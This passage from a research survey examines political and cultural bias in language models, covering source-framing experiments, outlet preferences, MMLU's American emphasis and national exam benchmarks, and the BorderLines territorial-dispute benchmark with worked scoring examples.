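This result is compatible with Feng and colleagues' finding, because Debevc and colleagues measured the effect of personas on all ten target groups together. If a persona made a model stricter about attacks on Christians and more lenient about attacks on Muslims, the two changes could cancel out.

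In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) gave six models personas from the extremes of the political compass and had them classify harmful content. Overall accuracy barely changed, but how readily a model labelled content as harmful varied with the persona's leaning. Decisions were more alike between personas from the same side than between personas from opposite sides, especially in the larger models. On a politically targeted task, the decisions tended to favour the persona's own side.

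Larger models can therefore make partisan judgements on request. Neither study shows that partisan training text would make them do so without a persona.

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, further trained a much larger model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on economics questions and answers that were factually defensible but leaned left or right. Its answers then shifted in the same direction on unrelated subjects, including criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. Its accuracy on a standard set of school mathematics problems stayed within one percentage point of the original model's, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the change.

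This result is causal evidence that a narrow set of slanted examples can shift a large model's answers broadly. Like the experiment with Chinese scripted news, though, it is about what a model writes about politics. It doesn't show whether the retrained GPT-4.1 would also judge hate speech or misinformation differently.

A model's judgements can be politically slanted even when its training examples have no partisan purpose. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) examines reward models, which score answers during post-training. Those trained to favour true statements over false ones, using everyday and scientific facts, still gave higher scores to left-leaning statements than to right-leaning ones. Researchers who use a model to score political slant therefore cannot assume that training it for truthfulness has made it neutral.

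### The same statement with a different author

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, changed only the stated author of each text. They used four models: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and one from the French company Mistral. Each model wrote 50 statements on each of 24 topics, such as lockdowns, health care and Taiwan's sovereignty, 4,800 in total.

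All four models then rated their agreement with every statement, from 0% to 100%, under ten conditions. In the blind condition, the prompt named no author. The other nine prompts attributed the statement to a person with no stated nationality, a person from China, France or the United States, an unnamed language model, or one of the four models. This produced 192,000 ratings.

In the blind condition, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writer and rater. It fell in all four models when the author became "a person from China". DeepSeek, the only Chinese model, had the largest drop, 6.18 points across all topics compared with the blind condition. On politics and international relations, which covered Taiwan and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, the drops were much larger for two of the models:

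| Model | Change for "a person from China" |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.43 points |
| Grok 2 | −14.22 points |
| Mistral | −4.51 points (not statistically significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.64 points |

In one example, DeepSeek rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when its author was described as "a person" and 0% when the author was described as "a person from China". Its explanation for the lower rating was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. The rating for a defence of press freedom fell from 95% to 20% for a similar reason.

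Germani and Spitale call this an anti-Chinese bias but attribute it to stereotyping rather than hostility. In their view, the models compare a statement with the position they associate with the author's government. Some results for other countries fit this explanation. Grok 2 rated a statement in favour of universal public health care at 95% when the author was described as "a person" and at 0% when the author was described as American, on the grounds that it did not match the American system. On Gaza, DeepSeek's ratings rose by 1.17 points for Chinese authors and fell by 1.47 for American ones.

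The experiment can't fully separate stereotyping from hostility, because many of the statements, which the models wrote themselves, conflicted with Chinese policy. A better test would add statements that support Beijing's positions. If naming a Chinese author raised agreement with those, stereotyping would be the better explanation.

Germani and Spitale go too far when they argue that the high blind ratings contradict the popular idea that models carry the ideologies of their home countries. The models rated texts written by models, which may be more moderate than what partisans write. Even with these texts, DeepSeek's blind ratings on Taiwan averaged 91.7% for its own statements but 56.26% for Grok 2's. In audits that compared answers instead of ratings, Waight and colleagues also found DeepSeek models much more favourable to China than their competitors.

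This experiment shows that the author label changed the ratings, but not that training text was the cause. A model could learn from news text to associate nationalities with official positions. Germani and Spitale acknowledge that post-training could have a similar effect if it rewards politically cautious answers.

### Outlet names and the choice of news

Outlet names can affect which news a person sees. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of these names on twelve mostly small models from six companies. Each model was given two versions of a story with the same content but different outlet labels, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. If only the content mattered, each outlet would be chosen about half the time.

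The larger models had clear preferences and ranked the outlets similarly, while the smallest models had weak preferences or none. The researchers call such preferences "latent source preferences" because they influence a model's choices even when nobody asks it to compare the outlets. When the researchers asked for a comparison directly, the rankings often differed from those implied by the models' choices, so a model's direct ranking of outlets is a poor predictor of what it will select.

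In a more realistic test, the models chose among real articles about 3,855 events from AllSides. For each event, a model received one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most models chose the right-leaning articles less often, and the gap widened when the outlets' names were visible. When Khan and colleagues swapped the names, the models chose right-leaning articles much more often if they carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet.

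Instructing models not to favour any outlet had little effect, and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) report in *Media Source Matters More Than Content* that the political bias of the news that models cite also depends more on the outlet than on the content.

Swapping labels shows that names influence the choice, but Khan and colleagues did not determine where the preferences come from. In their study, models from different companies produced similar rankings, possibly because of shared web text. But two models built on the same Llama base, with different post-training, had markedly different preferences, so pretraining cannot be the whole explanation.

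The researchers also searched ten pretraining corpora for documents that mention an outlet together with the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts did not explain the rankings. Fox News appeared with the phrase often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared less often and ranked high. This rules out only the very simple explanation that more mentions lead to a higher ranking, because the counts include both praise and criticism. A thousand pages accusing an outlet of lacking journalistic standards would give it a high count and might well teach a model to avoid it. Classifying the mentions as positive or negative would be a better test.

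### Neutral summaries of 1,018 events

Most models in the AllSides test chose right-leaning articles less often even without outlet names, so the texts must also have affected the choice. Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, looked for slant in summaries that models were asked to keep neutral. For each of 1,018 political events that left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets had all covered, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-7B summarized the centrist article.

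The researchers converted each summary and the left- and right-leaning articles on the same event into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They then calculated the cosine similarity between them,

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where a and b are the two lists. Texts with embeddings that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1. A summary that is closer to the right-leaning article than to the left-leaning one counts as leaning right.

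Most summaries were about equally similar to both articles. Gemini's leaned slightly further right than those of the other models. The largest difference, between Gemini and GPT-4o-mini, was 0.005 (0.14 standard deviations), which is statistically significant but very small. The other three models did not differ significantly.

The test could easily miss slant, however. Two articles about the same strike will have similar embeddings whether they blame the union or the employer, because they share a subject and most of their facts. The summaries could also reflect a slant in the centrist article, so that article's similarity to the other two would be a useful baseline. Zhang and colleagues presume that the biases they found come from pretraining data, but they did not vary or examine that data.

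A score for a whole text may also miss a few slanted sentences. In *Directional Hallucinations*, Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) had four models answer questions about political news articles and examined only the sentences in the answers that the article did not support. A classifier labelled most of these sentences left-leaning, even when the article came from a right-leaning outlet. The result depends on the classifier's accuracy, but it suggests slant may be concentrated in what a model adds to its source. Like the summary test, the study does not trace the lean to particular training text.

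### Weighing a source and prejudging it

A model that ignored sources completely would be a poor judge of news. Readers can rarely check a report of a private meeting, so they reasonably rely on the outlet's record. Probability theory gives a rule for how much that record should count:

odds after the report = odds before × (probability of the report if the claim is true / probability of the report if it is false).

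Suppose there is a 50% chance that a minister held a secret meeting. A careful outlet is nine times as likely to report the meeting if it happened as if it did not, and a careless outlet is 1.5 times as likely. A report from the careful outlet then raises the probability to 90%, while a report from the careless one raises it to 60%.

Suppose each report includes a signed record that the outlet could not have forged, and that is 99 times as likely to exist if the meeting took place than if it did not. The odds that the meeting took place become 891 to 1 and 148.5 to 1, or probabilities of 99.9% and 99.3%. The record reduces the difference made by the outlet's reputation from 30 percentage points to less than one.

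Weighing a source means using relevant facts about its reliability, and relying on them less as the text provides better evidence. Prejudging means judging a text by its source label when the label is irrelevant or the text already answers the question.

DeepSeek's 0% rating for the statement on Taiwan is a clear case of prejudice. The model was asked to rate its agreement with the argument for recognising Taiwan, and the author's nationality does not change that argument. It might only help someone guess whether a Chinese author would make it. A Chinese dissident would receive a lower rating because they disagreed with the government.

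*Whose Side Are You On?* (2025) reports an experiment in which models classified YouTube videos by political leaning. Naming the channel improved accuracy, which is reasonable because a short title often reveals little about a political video's slant. But it also led the models to wrongly assign the channel's leaning to non-political news, where the titles contained no political position.

In some of Khan and colleagues' results, the models seem to weigh sources sensibly. When recommending research papers, they chose those labelled with the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health topics but only 19% for computer vision, where a medical journal's reputation is much less relevant. These percentages do not measure how strongly the models relied on the journal's name, though. When two texts have the same content, the models can choose between them only by label, so even a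 slight preference can lead them to pick the same label nearly every time.

Other results are hard to defend as weighing a source's reliability. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons under its full name but in only 53% under its X handle, although the organisation and its record are the same. Models also reacted differently to an outlet's age depending on whether the prompt gave the number of years or the founding date.

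The preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets is harder to classify. It could be partly reasonable if the right-leaning outlets in the set have worse records on accuracy, but it is political prejudice if their records are equally good. Khan and colleagues sorted the outlets by political leaning, which does not separate these explanations. Comparing outlets with similar accuracy ratings but opposite leanings would separate them.

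The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a news release about Germani and Spitale's study, recommends asking a model to judge a text twice, once with the source named and once without. A large difference between the two judgements shows the effect of naming the source, and a person can then decide whether the source's record justifies that difference.

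## Examination questions as benchmarks: MMLU, its translations and national alternatives

Many benchmarks consist of examination questions that exam boards write for students in one country. Developers use these benchmarks to compare models that people use worldwide.

### American examinations in MMLU

The best-known benchmark of this kind is MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It has about 14,000 four-option test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law.

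Many MMLU questions come from American examinations or practice material for them. The professional medicine questions come from the US Medical Licensing Examination, on which a test-taker at the 95th percentile gets about 87% right. The high-school psychology questions resemble those in Advanced Placement examinations, which American pupils can take for college credit.

Several MMLU subjects are tied to the United States, including high-school US history, US foreign policy, high-school government and politics, and professional law. Others have general titles but contain questions specific to the United States. One accounting question concerns the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of rules for business transactions that American states have adopted. It asks when a seller implicitly promises that goods suit the buyer's purpose. The instructions for the moral scenarios subject tell the model to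 judge actions by moral standards in the US.

### Which questions are culturally sensitive

Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, measured how much of the test depends on knowledge of this kind. They had 200 annotators, some of them paid professionals, review 50 questions from each of the 57 subjects. The annotators marked whether answering correctly required knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect. At least three people reviewed each question, and a label counted if at least half of them applied it. Questions with at least one label formed the culturally sensitive subset, and the rest formed the culturally agnostic one.

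The annotators found 792 culturally sensitive questions among the 2,850, or 28%. Most were in the humanities and social sciences.

| Subject area | Questions reviewed | Culturally sensitive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 650 | 442 | 68% |
| Social sciences | 600 | 208 | 35% |
| Business | 200 | 36 | 18% |
| Medicine | 350 | 19 | 5% |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 950 | 23 | 2% |
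| Other | 100 | 64 | 64% |

Among questions that required knowledge of a single region, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. Nearly 90% of the North American labels were for the United States. Of the cultural labels, 86.5% were for Western culture, 4% for South Asian and 1.1% for African.

The 28% figure depends on a broad definition of cultural or regional knowledge. The annotators' guide included David Hume's philosophy, logical fallacies and imperial units, and more than 80% of the philosophy questions ended up in the sensitive subset. If the guide had covered only national laws, institutions and history, the share would have been lower. In other subjects, the annotators may have missed questions whose answers vary by place. They marked every clinical knowledge question as agnostic, although treatment guidelines differ between countries.

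The 28% figure also comes from a sample that weights every subject equally, while MMLU's subjects vary greatly in size. Professional law and moral scenarios make up about 17% of the full test but only 3.5% of the sample. Since the annotators found every moral scenarios question they reviewed to be culturally sensitive, the share in the full test is probably higher.

### Translating the test

Developers often test models in other languages by translating MMLU. *Multilingual European Language Models* (Barth and Rehm, 2025) points out that translation is cheap and that scores are comparable across languages because every language has the same questions. But translation doesn't change what the questions are about, so a test in Hindi can still include questions about American contract law.

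Translation can also introduce errors. Singh and colleagues used Google Translate to produce versions of MMLU in 41 languages, then asked native speakers to correct some of them. They also used professional translations that OpenAI had published. The reviewers made 7,565 edits, changing 36.9% of the translations they reviewed. Many edits improved the fluency of a translation whose meaning was already clear, so the 36.9% figure is not an error rate. Barth and Rehm cite a check of another set of machine-translated benchmarks that found error rates of up to 2.3%. One badly translated option can change a multiple-choice question, for example by making two answers correct.

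Models sometimes score higher on a worse translation. In Yoruba, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better on machine translations than on human ones, although in French models generally did better on human translations. Singh and colleagues suggest that these models learned Yoruba largely from machine-translated text, which would make the machine translations closer to their training data. A developer who relied on the machine-translated test would overestimate how well the models understand Yoruba as people write it.

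### How the mix of questions changes a ranking

Suppose model A answers 80% of culturally sensitive questions correctly and 70% of agnostic ones, while model B answers 70% and 73%. If 28% of the questions are sensitive, their scores are

A = 0.28 × 80 + 0.72 × 70 = 72.8

B = 0.28 × 70 + 0.72 × 73 = 72.2.

Model A scores higher on the whole test, but Model B scores higher on the agnostic questions alone. The two models tie when sensitive questions make up 3/13 of the test, or about 23%. The proportion of sensitive questions therefore determines which model scores higher overall, even if every answer in the key is right.

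A's lead may also be weak evidence of its knowledge of other cultures. Suppose 86.5% of the sensitive questions concern the West, and A gets 85% of those right but only 48% of the rest, while B gets 70% of both kinds right. A then averages 80% on the sensitive questions, ahead of B's 70%. If the test gave both kinds equal weight, A's average would fall to 66.5%, below B's.

Singh and colleagues looked for changes in rank among 14 models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. In each language, they ranked the models on all 2,850 questions and then on each subset. On average, 3.4 models changed rank on the agnostic questions, moving a total of 3.7 places, while 5.7 models changed rank on the sensitive questions, moving a total of 7.3 places. The difference was largest in some widely spoken languages, such as Chinese, in which four models changed rank on the agnostic questions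 and 12 on the sensitive ones.

These figures overstate the effect of culture. The agnostic subset makes up 72% of the full sample, so its ranking is bound to resemble the full ranking more closely. The sensitive subset is also smaller, so its scores are less precise. For a model that gets 70% right, the 95% margin of error is about 3.2 percentage points on the 792 sensitive questions and 2.0 on the 2,058 agnostic ones. Comparing the sensitive subset with random subsets of 792 questions would show how many of the changes are due to chance.

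The two subsets also differ in subject matter. Humanities questions make up 56% of the sensitive subset and 10% of the agnostic one, while science, technology and mathematics questions make up 3% of the sensitive subset and 45% of the agnostic one. A model that is good at history and poor at algebra would therefore rank higher on the sensitive subset than on the agnostic one, even if it had no more knowledge of any culture than its competitors.

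The larger open models averaged 66.8% on sensitive questions and 61.6% on agnostic ones. The order reversed on Global-MMLU Lite, a smaller test that Singh and colleagues built with 200 questions of each kind per language and a more even mix of subjects, so the higher score on sensitive questions in the full test may not mean that cultural knowledge is easy for the models. Rankings on the smaller test still changed more on the sensitive questions, which is better evidence for an effect of culture because the two halves are equal in size. With only 200 questions, though, the margin of error for each score is more than six points.

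### Examinations from 52 countries

Instead of translating American questions, researchers can collect examinations that each country wrote for its own people. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) gathered 197,243 multiple-choice questions in 44 languages from 52 countries. The sources include school and university examinations, professional tests for lawyers and doctors, and tests for driving and boating licences. Native speakers checked that the questions had been copied correctly.

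The questions depend on place much more than MMLU's do. Romanou and colleagues classified 34.4% as region-agnostic, in subjects such as mathematics and physics. Another 18.8% concerned local laws, procedures or clinical guidelines, and 16.4% concerned culture or history. The remaining 30.4% were in fields such as business, where an answer might require some regional context. These labels are rough because they were applied to whole examinations, so a question about percentages in a Greek business exam would count as regional.

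Local examinations make a benchmark more relevant to people in each country but make scores harder to compare across languages. If a model scores 80% on Estonian questions and 65% on Thai ones, the gap may reflect better knowledge of Estonia, better comprehension of Estonian, or an easier Estonian exam.

Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, addressed part of this problem by adding an English translation of every question. Their new benchmark has more than 220,000 questions in 91 languages from 86 countries. It also separates four types of question:

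- The answer is the same everywhere, as in physics.
- The answer depends on the country, as with speed limits or the voting age.
- The question concerns one region, but the answer is widely documented, as with major historical events.
- The answer appears mainly in local sources, as with folk practices or regional dishes.

GPT-5.5 assigned the types, and its labels matched human annotators' labels in 76% of a sample. The table shows some of the accuracy scores, with the original language first and the English translation second.

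| Type of question | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same everywhere | 81.1 / 75.5 | 78.7 / 76.0 | 77.0 / 76.0 | 70.9 / 72.1 |
| Depends on country | 77.7 / 69.7 | 76.2 / 71.6 | 75.9 / 67.7 | 66.5 / 65.2 |
| Widely documented | 86.4 / 81.7 | 86.1 / 82.5 | 83.3 / 82.2 | 80.0 / 77.9 |
| Mainly local sources | 75.2 / 63.3 | 72.5 / 63.4 | 67.0 / 60.8 | 57.0 / 51.0 |

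Regional questions are not necessarily harder than universal ones. All four models did best on widely documented regional facts and worst on facts found mainly in local sources. The gap was 11 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 23 for Gemma 4, so a benchmark limited to famous events and people would greatly overstate a model's regional knowledge.

The three commercial models in the table did better in the original language on every type of question. The advantage was largest for local knowledge, where Gemini lost 11.9 points in English, compared with 5.6 on questions with the same answer everywhere. Poor translation might explain a loss on both types, but the larger loss on local knowledge suggests that the original wording also helped the model recall local facts. For example, a dish or custom may have no established English name.

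Translating a question into English can also remove a clue about which country it concerns. If a driving test in Estonian asks for the speed limit in towns, the language suggests that the question is about Estonia, but an English translation doesn't indicate the country unless the translator adds it. This may be why Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.2 points on questions whose answers depend on the country but only 1.0 on those with universal answers.

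Translation also affected the ranking. Across all questions, Gemini led GPT-5.5 by 79.7% to 77.5% in the original languages, but GPT-5.5 led by 71.3% to 71.2% in English. The English gap is negligible, and GPT-5.5 may have had an advantage because it wrote the English translations. The researchers also ran GPT-5.5 with low reasoning effort, so its scores probably understate its ability.

### Marxism and Mao Zedong Thought as exam subjects

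A national examination is made for local students, but it also reflects what the government wants them to learn. Chinese benchmarks are a good example because political theory is compulsory in Chinese education.

C-Eval, a Chinese benchmark, is one of the most widely used national alternatives to MMLU. According to *WisdomBot* (2025), which used C-Eval to test a model for education, it has 13,948 multiple-choice questions in 52 disciplines, from middle school to vocational level. The disciplines include Marxism and Mao Zedong Thought. CMMLU, another Chinese benchmark modelled on MMLU, has 67 topics, including Marxist theory. Romanou and colleagues took almost 40% of INCLUDE, their 2024 collection, from existing benchmarks, including CMMLU.

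In *M3KE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2023) collected 20,477 questions in 71 subjects, covering Chinese education from primary school to university. The subjects include the basic principles of Marxism, an introduction to Mao Zedong Thought, and current affairs and politics. They argue that a Chinese translation of MMLU would be a poor substitute, because it would leave out subjects such as Chinese medicine and Chinese law and would test knowledge that may be missing from Chinese training text.

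One of their sample questions supports this argument. A man puts what he believes is poison in someone's food, regrets it and takes the victim to hospital, where doctors find the substance was harmless. The model must decide whether this is no crime, an attempted crime, an abandoned crime or a completed one. The right answer depends on how Chinese criminal law treats attempts and changes of heart, which a translated American law exam would not test.

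Questions on political theory are harder to interpret. An invented example is "What is the fundamental driving force of social development?", with the options great leaders, geography, population growth, and the conflict between productive forces and relations of production. Under a Marxist answer key, the last option would be correct.

If the question began with "According to Marx", anyone who had read Marx could answer it, including his opponents. Without those words, the answer key treats a contested theory as fact. Even then, a student who rejects Marxism can work out which answer the examiner wants, and so can a model. A correct answer therefore shows that the model knows the doctrine, or at least what an examiner will accept, but not whether it would present the doctrine as true to someone who asked about history.

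MMLU contains questions with the same problem. In one, the test-taker must choose the most compelling criticism of a distinction drawn by the American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn. In another, the test-taker must identify the key difference between American expansion before and after 1865, and one option is that expansion was "based on markets rather than territory" after that year. Lawyers and historians could reasonably disagree about these questions, but the answer key allows only one choice for each.

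M3KE's results illustrate why scores can't establish whether a model agrees with a doctrine. The best model Liu and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, got 53.8% of the social science questions right, compared with 36.7% for the best Chinese model. Those questions cover political theory, but also law, psychology and education. A high score would not show that GPT-3.5 agreed with Marxism. It would not rule out the influence of official views either, since Waight and colleagues later found that the model's answers about China were more favourable in Chinese than in English.

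Overall scores are even less informative about political slant. In *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation* (2024), researchers further trained Mistral's Mixtral model on Chinese text. Its accuracy on C-Eval's test questions fell from 46.1% to 43.1% when the prompt contained no worked examples. C-Eval's overall score combines Marxism with mathematics and medicine, so it can fall even if the model has learned more political theory.

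A better test would put each question to the model in three ways, first naming the doctrine, then leaving the name out, and finally asking for an open answer in an ordinary conversation. A model that gave the Marxist answer only when the question named Marx would be able to reproduce the theory without presenting it as fact. If it gave that answer in all three cases, it would be presenting the theory as fact.

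### Political questions removed from Xiezhi

Gu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) removed much of this material from *Xiezhi*, another Chinese benchmark. They assembled 249,587 questions in 516 disciplines, then selected two smaller sets, of 14,041 and 10,746 questions, for testing in Chinese and English. They told annotators to delete questions about politics and military matters from the smaller sets. They also removed whole disciplines, including Marxist theory, the history of the Chinese Communist Party, classical Chinese literature and dozens of military subjects.

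Gu and colleagues explain that they wanted the sets to be less centred on China, considered military material unsuitable for open distribution, and thought some of the cultural questions too hard even for Chinese models. They acknowledge that questions from Chinese exams, checked by Chinese graduate students, may still reflect Chinese political standards and values.

The deletions reduce the risk that a model will gain points by repeating party doctrine. But they also remove ancient poetry, which is not partisan. A model could do well on the smaller sets without knowing anything about Chinese literature or China's governing party.

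For questions that involve common Chinese values, Gu and colleagues took the less drastic step of adding "In China" at the beginning. The phrase specifies whose view the answer key reflects, so a model can answer correctly without treating that view as universal. The same method would work for many MMLU questions. Adding "Under American law" to the accounting question would make it fairer to a model trained on several legal systems, although it would still test only one of them.

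### Why a shared slant raises the score

A model can also do well on a slanted benchmark because its guesses lean the same way as the answer key. *DLAMA* (Keleg and Magdy, 2023) examined this in LAMA, a benchmark that tests factual knowledge with fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "The capital of England is ___". LAMA's facts come from a collection matched to English Wikipedia summaries. In the categories that involve people or places, 63.6% of the facts concerned 21 Western countries. Researchers had translated the benchmark into 53 languages, and every version kept this imbalance.

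Some categories had a very common answer. For questions about a person's native language, the correct answer was French 60.14% of the time. A program that always answered "French" would therefore score about 60%, the same as a model that knew the native languages of 60% of the people.

Questions about religion had a different slant, with "Islam" the correct answer to 53.7% of them. Keleg and Magdy found that when mBERT, an early multilingual model from Google, answered incorrectly, its answers often varied with the language of the question. Buddhism was its most common answer in Thai, and Hinduism was its most common in Tamil. It scored high in Arabic, but the researchers could not tell whether this reflected factual knowledge or biased guesses that happened to be correct.

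The wording of the prompt also lowered the model's accuracy in English, which was only 1.5%. The model had to complete the sentence "[X] is affiliated with the [Y] religion", where "Muslim" fits better grammatically than "Islam", but the answer key usually required "Islam".

Keleg and Magdy built a benchmark with contrasting sets of facts to make such guesses easier to detect. It pairs facts about Western countries with facts about Arab, Asian or South American ones, using up to 1,000 facts of each type from each side. Suppose 60 of 100 people in a Western set are native French speakers, but only 5 of 100 in an Arab set are. A program that always answers "French" would score 60% on the first set and 5% on the second, while a model that has learned 60% of the answers in each set would score 60% on both.

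On the balanced benchmark, mBERT did better on Western facts than on others. Models trained on a single language, such as Arabic, English or Korean, tended to do better on facts from countries culturally closer to that language. These differences would be hard to see in a single score on a mostly Western test.

The same thing can happen in examinations. A model that answers every legal question as if it were about the United States will do well on MMLU's professional law questions, but it could mislead a user in Kenya. A model that answers from the Communist Party's view of history will do well on a Chinese politics exam. In both cases, a model that can answer from several views and selects the one the examiner wants can get the same score.

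Singh and colleagues warn that developers who optimise models for translated MMLU may adapt them to its Western emphasis.

### Whether to drop culturally sensitive questions

The simplest response to MMLU's American slant would be to remove the culturally sensitive questions and keep the culturally agnostic ones. This makes sense for a developer who wants to know whether a model can reason as well in Swahili as in English. The developer would learn little about this from a wrong answer on American constitutional history, and more from a wrong answer in algebra. Removing the sensitive questions would also stop knowledge about the United States from raising a model's rank in languages whose speakers rarely need that knowledge.

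But the remaining test would cover a much narrower range of knowledge. Science, technology and mathematics would make up 45% of the questions and medicine another 16%, while the humanities would fall from 23% to 10%. A model that knew nothing about African history or Indian law could get a perfect score, even though the gap in its knowledge would still affect users.

Barth and Rehm add that culture shapes reasoning and communication, so a test that ignores it leaves out part of what people need from a multilingual model. They also note that benchmarks built from local examinations have cultural biases. Some of that bias is intentional in a test of local knowledge. A Greek driving test, for example, should favour a model that knows Greek traffic law. Bias is harder to defend when the exam requires one side's answer to a political dispute, because people in the same country may disagree with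 the official answer.

Singh and colleagues recommend keeping both kinds of question and reporting the scores separately. In the invented ranking, readers would see that model A leads by 10 points on sensitive questions and trails by three on agnostic ones, which is more useful than seeing only its overall lead of 0.6 points. Separate scores would not correct the regional imbalance within the sensitive subset, where a model can still score well mostly by knowing about the United States. To correct that, developers would need to add questions from other countries and report those scores by country.

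## Questions on which governments disagree

Governments give different official answers to some questions. A benchmark that asks which country owns a disputed island needs an answer key, and any key will contradict at least one government. BorderLines, a benchmark on territorial disputes, uses Wikipedia as its authority. The American and Chinese governments have set their own political tests for language models.

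### Territorial disputes in 49 languages

Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, built BorderLines from an English Wikipedia list of territorial disputes as of May 2023. They kept current disputes over land between at least two countries, 251 territories in all. For 161 of these, the list gives a single controller, the country with official authority over the territory. The other 90 have no single controller, so the key has no correct answer for them.

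Each question has the same form as "Is Ceuta a territory of A) Spain or B) Morocco?" The researchers asked it in English and in the main language of each claimant, in this case Spanish and Arabic. They counted 726 questions in 49 languages, while later papers report 720. They translated the sentence and the place names separately to reduce the risk of Google Translate adding its own slant.

The model has to choose one country, so the scoring does not allow for an accurate answer such as "Spain governs Ceuta and Morocco claims it." When the researchers asked GPT-4 about Crimea in Russian, it chose Russia but noted the international recognition of Ukraine's claim. When they asked in Ukrainian, it chose Ukraine and noted that the annexation was illegal. Only the chosen country counts, so the scores understate how much the two answers agree.

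### Calculating the three measures

BorderLines compares answers in pairs. A pair scores 100 if both answers name the same country and 0 if they don't. The three measures are

agreement with Wikipedia = score for the English answer paired with Wikipedia's controller

consistency = average score over all pairs of the model's answers in different languages

gap between claimants = (C − N) / N,

where C is the agreement with Wikipedia in the controller's language and N is the average agreement in the other claimants' languages.

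Suppose Norland controls the island of Varn, and Estmark and Southmere also claim it. A model gives these answers:

| Language of the question | Answer | Agreement with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| English | Norland | 100 |
| Norland's language | Norland | 100 |
| Estmark's language | Estmark | 0 |
| Southmere's language | Norland | 100 |

The model's agreement with Wikipedia is 100, because only the English answer counts. The four answers make six pairs, three of which match, so consistency is 50. C is 100 and N is (0 + 100) / 2 = 50, so the gap is (100 − 50) / 50 = 1, or 100%.

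If the model had answered "Estmark" in all four languages, its consistency score would have been a perfect 100. A high score therefore means that the model gives the same answer in every language, even if that answer is one government's claim.

The gap can't be calculated for a single territory when there are only two claimants and the model picks whichever one's language it is asked in, because N is then 0 and the formula divides by zero. The published gaps for GPT-4 match the formula when C and N are averages across many territories. The table shows how these gaps changed when Li and colleagues told the model to answer as a particular kind of person.

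| Instruction to GPT-4 | C | N | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the most likely country | 76.9 | 63.2 | 21.6% |
| Answer as a UN peacekeeper | 74.6 | 67.7 | 10.2% |
| Answer as a citizen of the country whose language is used | 80.6 | 60.3 | 33.8% |

The peacekeeper instruction halved the gap, but the consistency of answers fell from 65.6 to 56.3 on territories without a single controller. On the Golan Heights, for example, GPT-4 chose Israel in both Hebrew and Arabic under the plain instruction, but under the peacekeeper instruction it chose Israel in Hebrew and Syria in Arabic.

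One measure can also improve while another gets worse. The 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, had a gap of 94.2%. After training to follow instructions, the same model, called BLOOMZ, had a gap of 37.1%, mainly because its answers favored the controller more often in the other claimants' languages. But its agreement with Wikipedia in English fell from 58.4 to 50.3.

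### Agreement with Wikipedia as a measure of factuality

The researchers call agreement with Wikipedia "factual recall", and "factuality" in their later papers. They acknowledge that disputed territories have "no ground-truth", so they avoid calling their scores "accuracy".

Whether the word "factuality" is justified depends on how one reads the question "Is this a territory of Israel or Syria?" It can mean "Which country runs it?", which one can answer by finding out whose police and courts operate there, or "Which country has the right to it?", which is what the governments dispute. According to Li and colleagues, Israel controls the Golan Heights, but the territory is internationally recognised as part of Syria. A model that can state both facts may still answer "Syria" because it treats the question as one about law.

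GPT-4's English answers agreed with Wikipedia 79.5% of the time. Some of the remaining answers may be mistakes about who governs a place, and others may come from reading the question as one about legal sovereignty, but the score counts them all as the same error. Asking both "Which country administers the Golan Heights?" and "Which country do most UN members recognise as sovereign there?" would separate the two cases, and a researcher can check both answers without taking a side.

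Wikipedia, used as the authority, may also not be neutral. In a follow-up, *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) argue that Wikipedia's neutral-point-of-view rule should keep articles in different languages fairly neutral, but they accept that it can't guarantee this. They tried to check by labelling thousands of Wikipedia passages according to which claimant each supported. GPT-4o's labels matched those of human annotators reasonably well on whether a passage was relevant (an F1 score of 76%), but agreement on viewpoint was low. The researchers found that the texts were too subtle for either people or models to label reliably, so Wikipedia's neutrality on these disputes remains mostly an assumption.

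The measure also covers only English answers, so a model that agreed with Wikipedia on every territory in English would have a perfect "factuality" score even if it contradicted Wikipedia in Arabic. "Agreement with Wikipedia" would be a more accurate name for the measure.

### Answers after reading Wikipedia or state media

Many chatbots look up documents before they answer, a method called retrieval. Their answers then depend on what they find as well as on what they learned in training.

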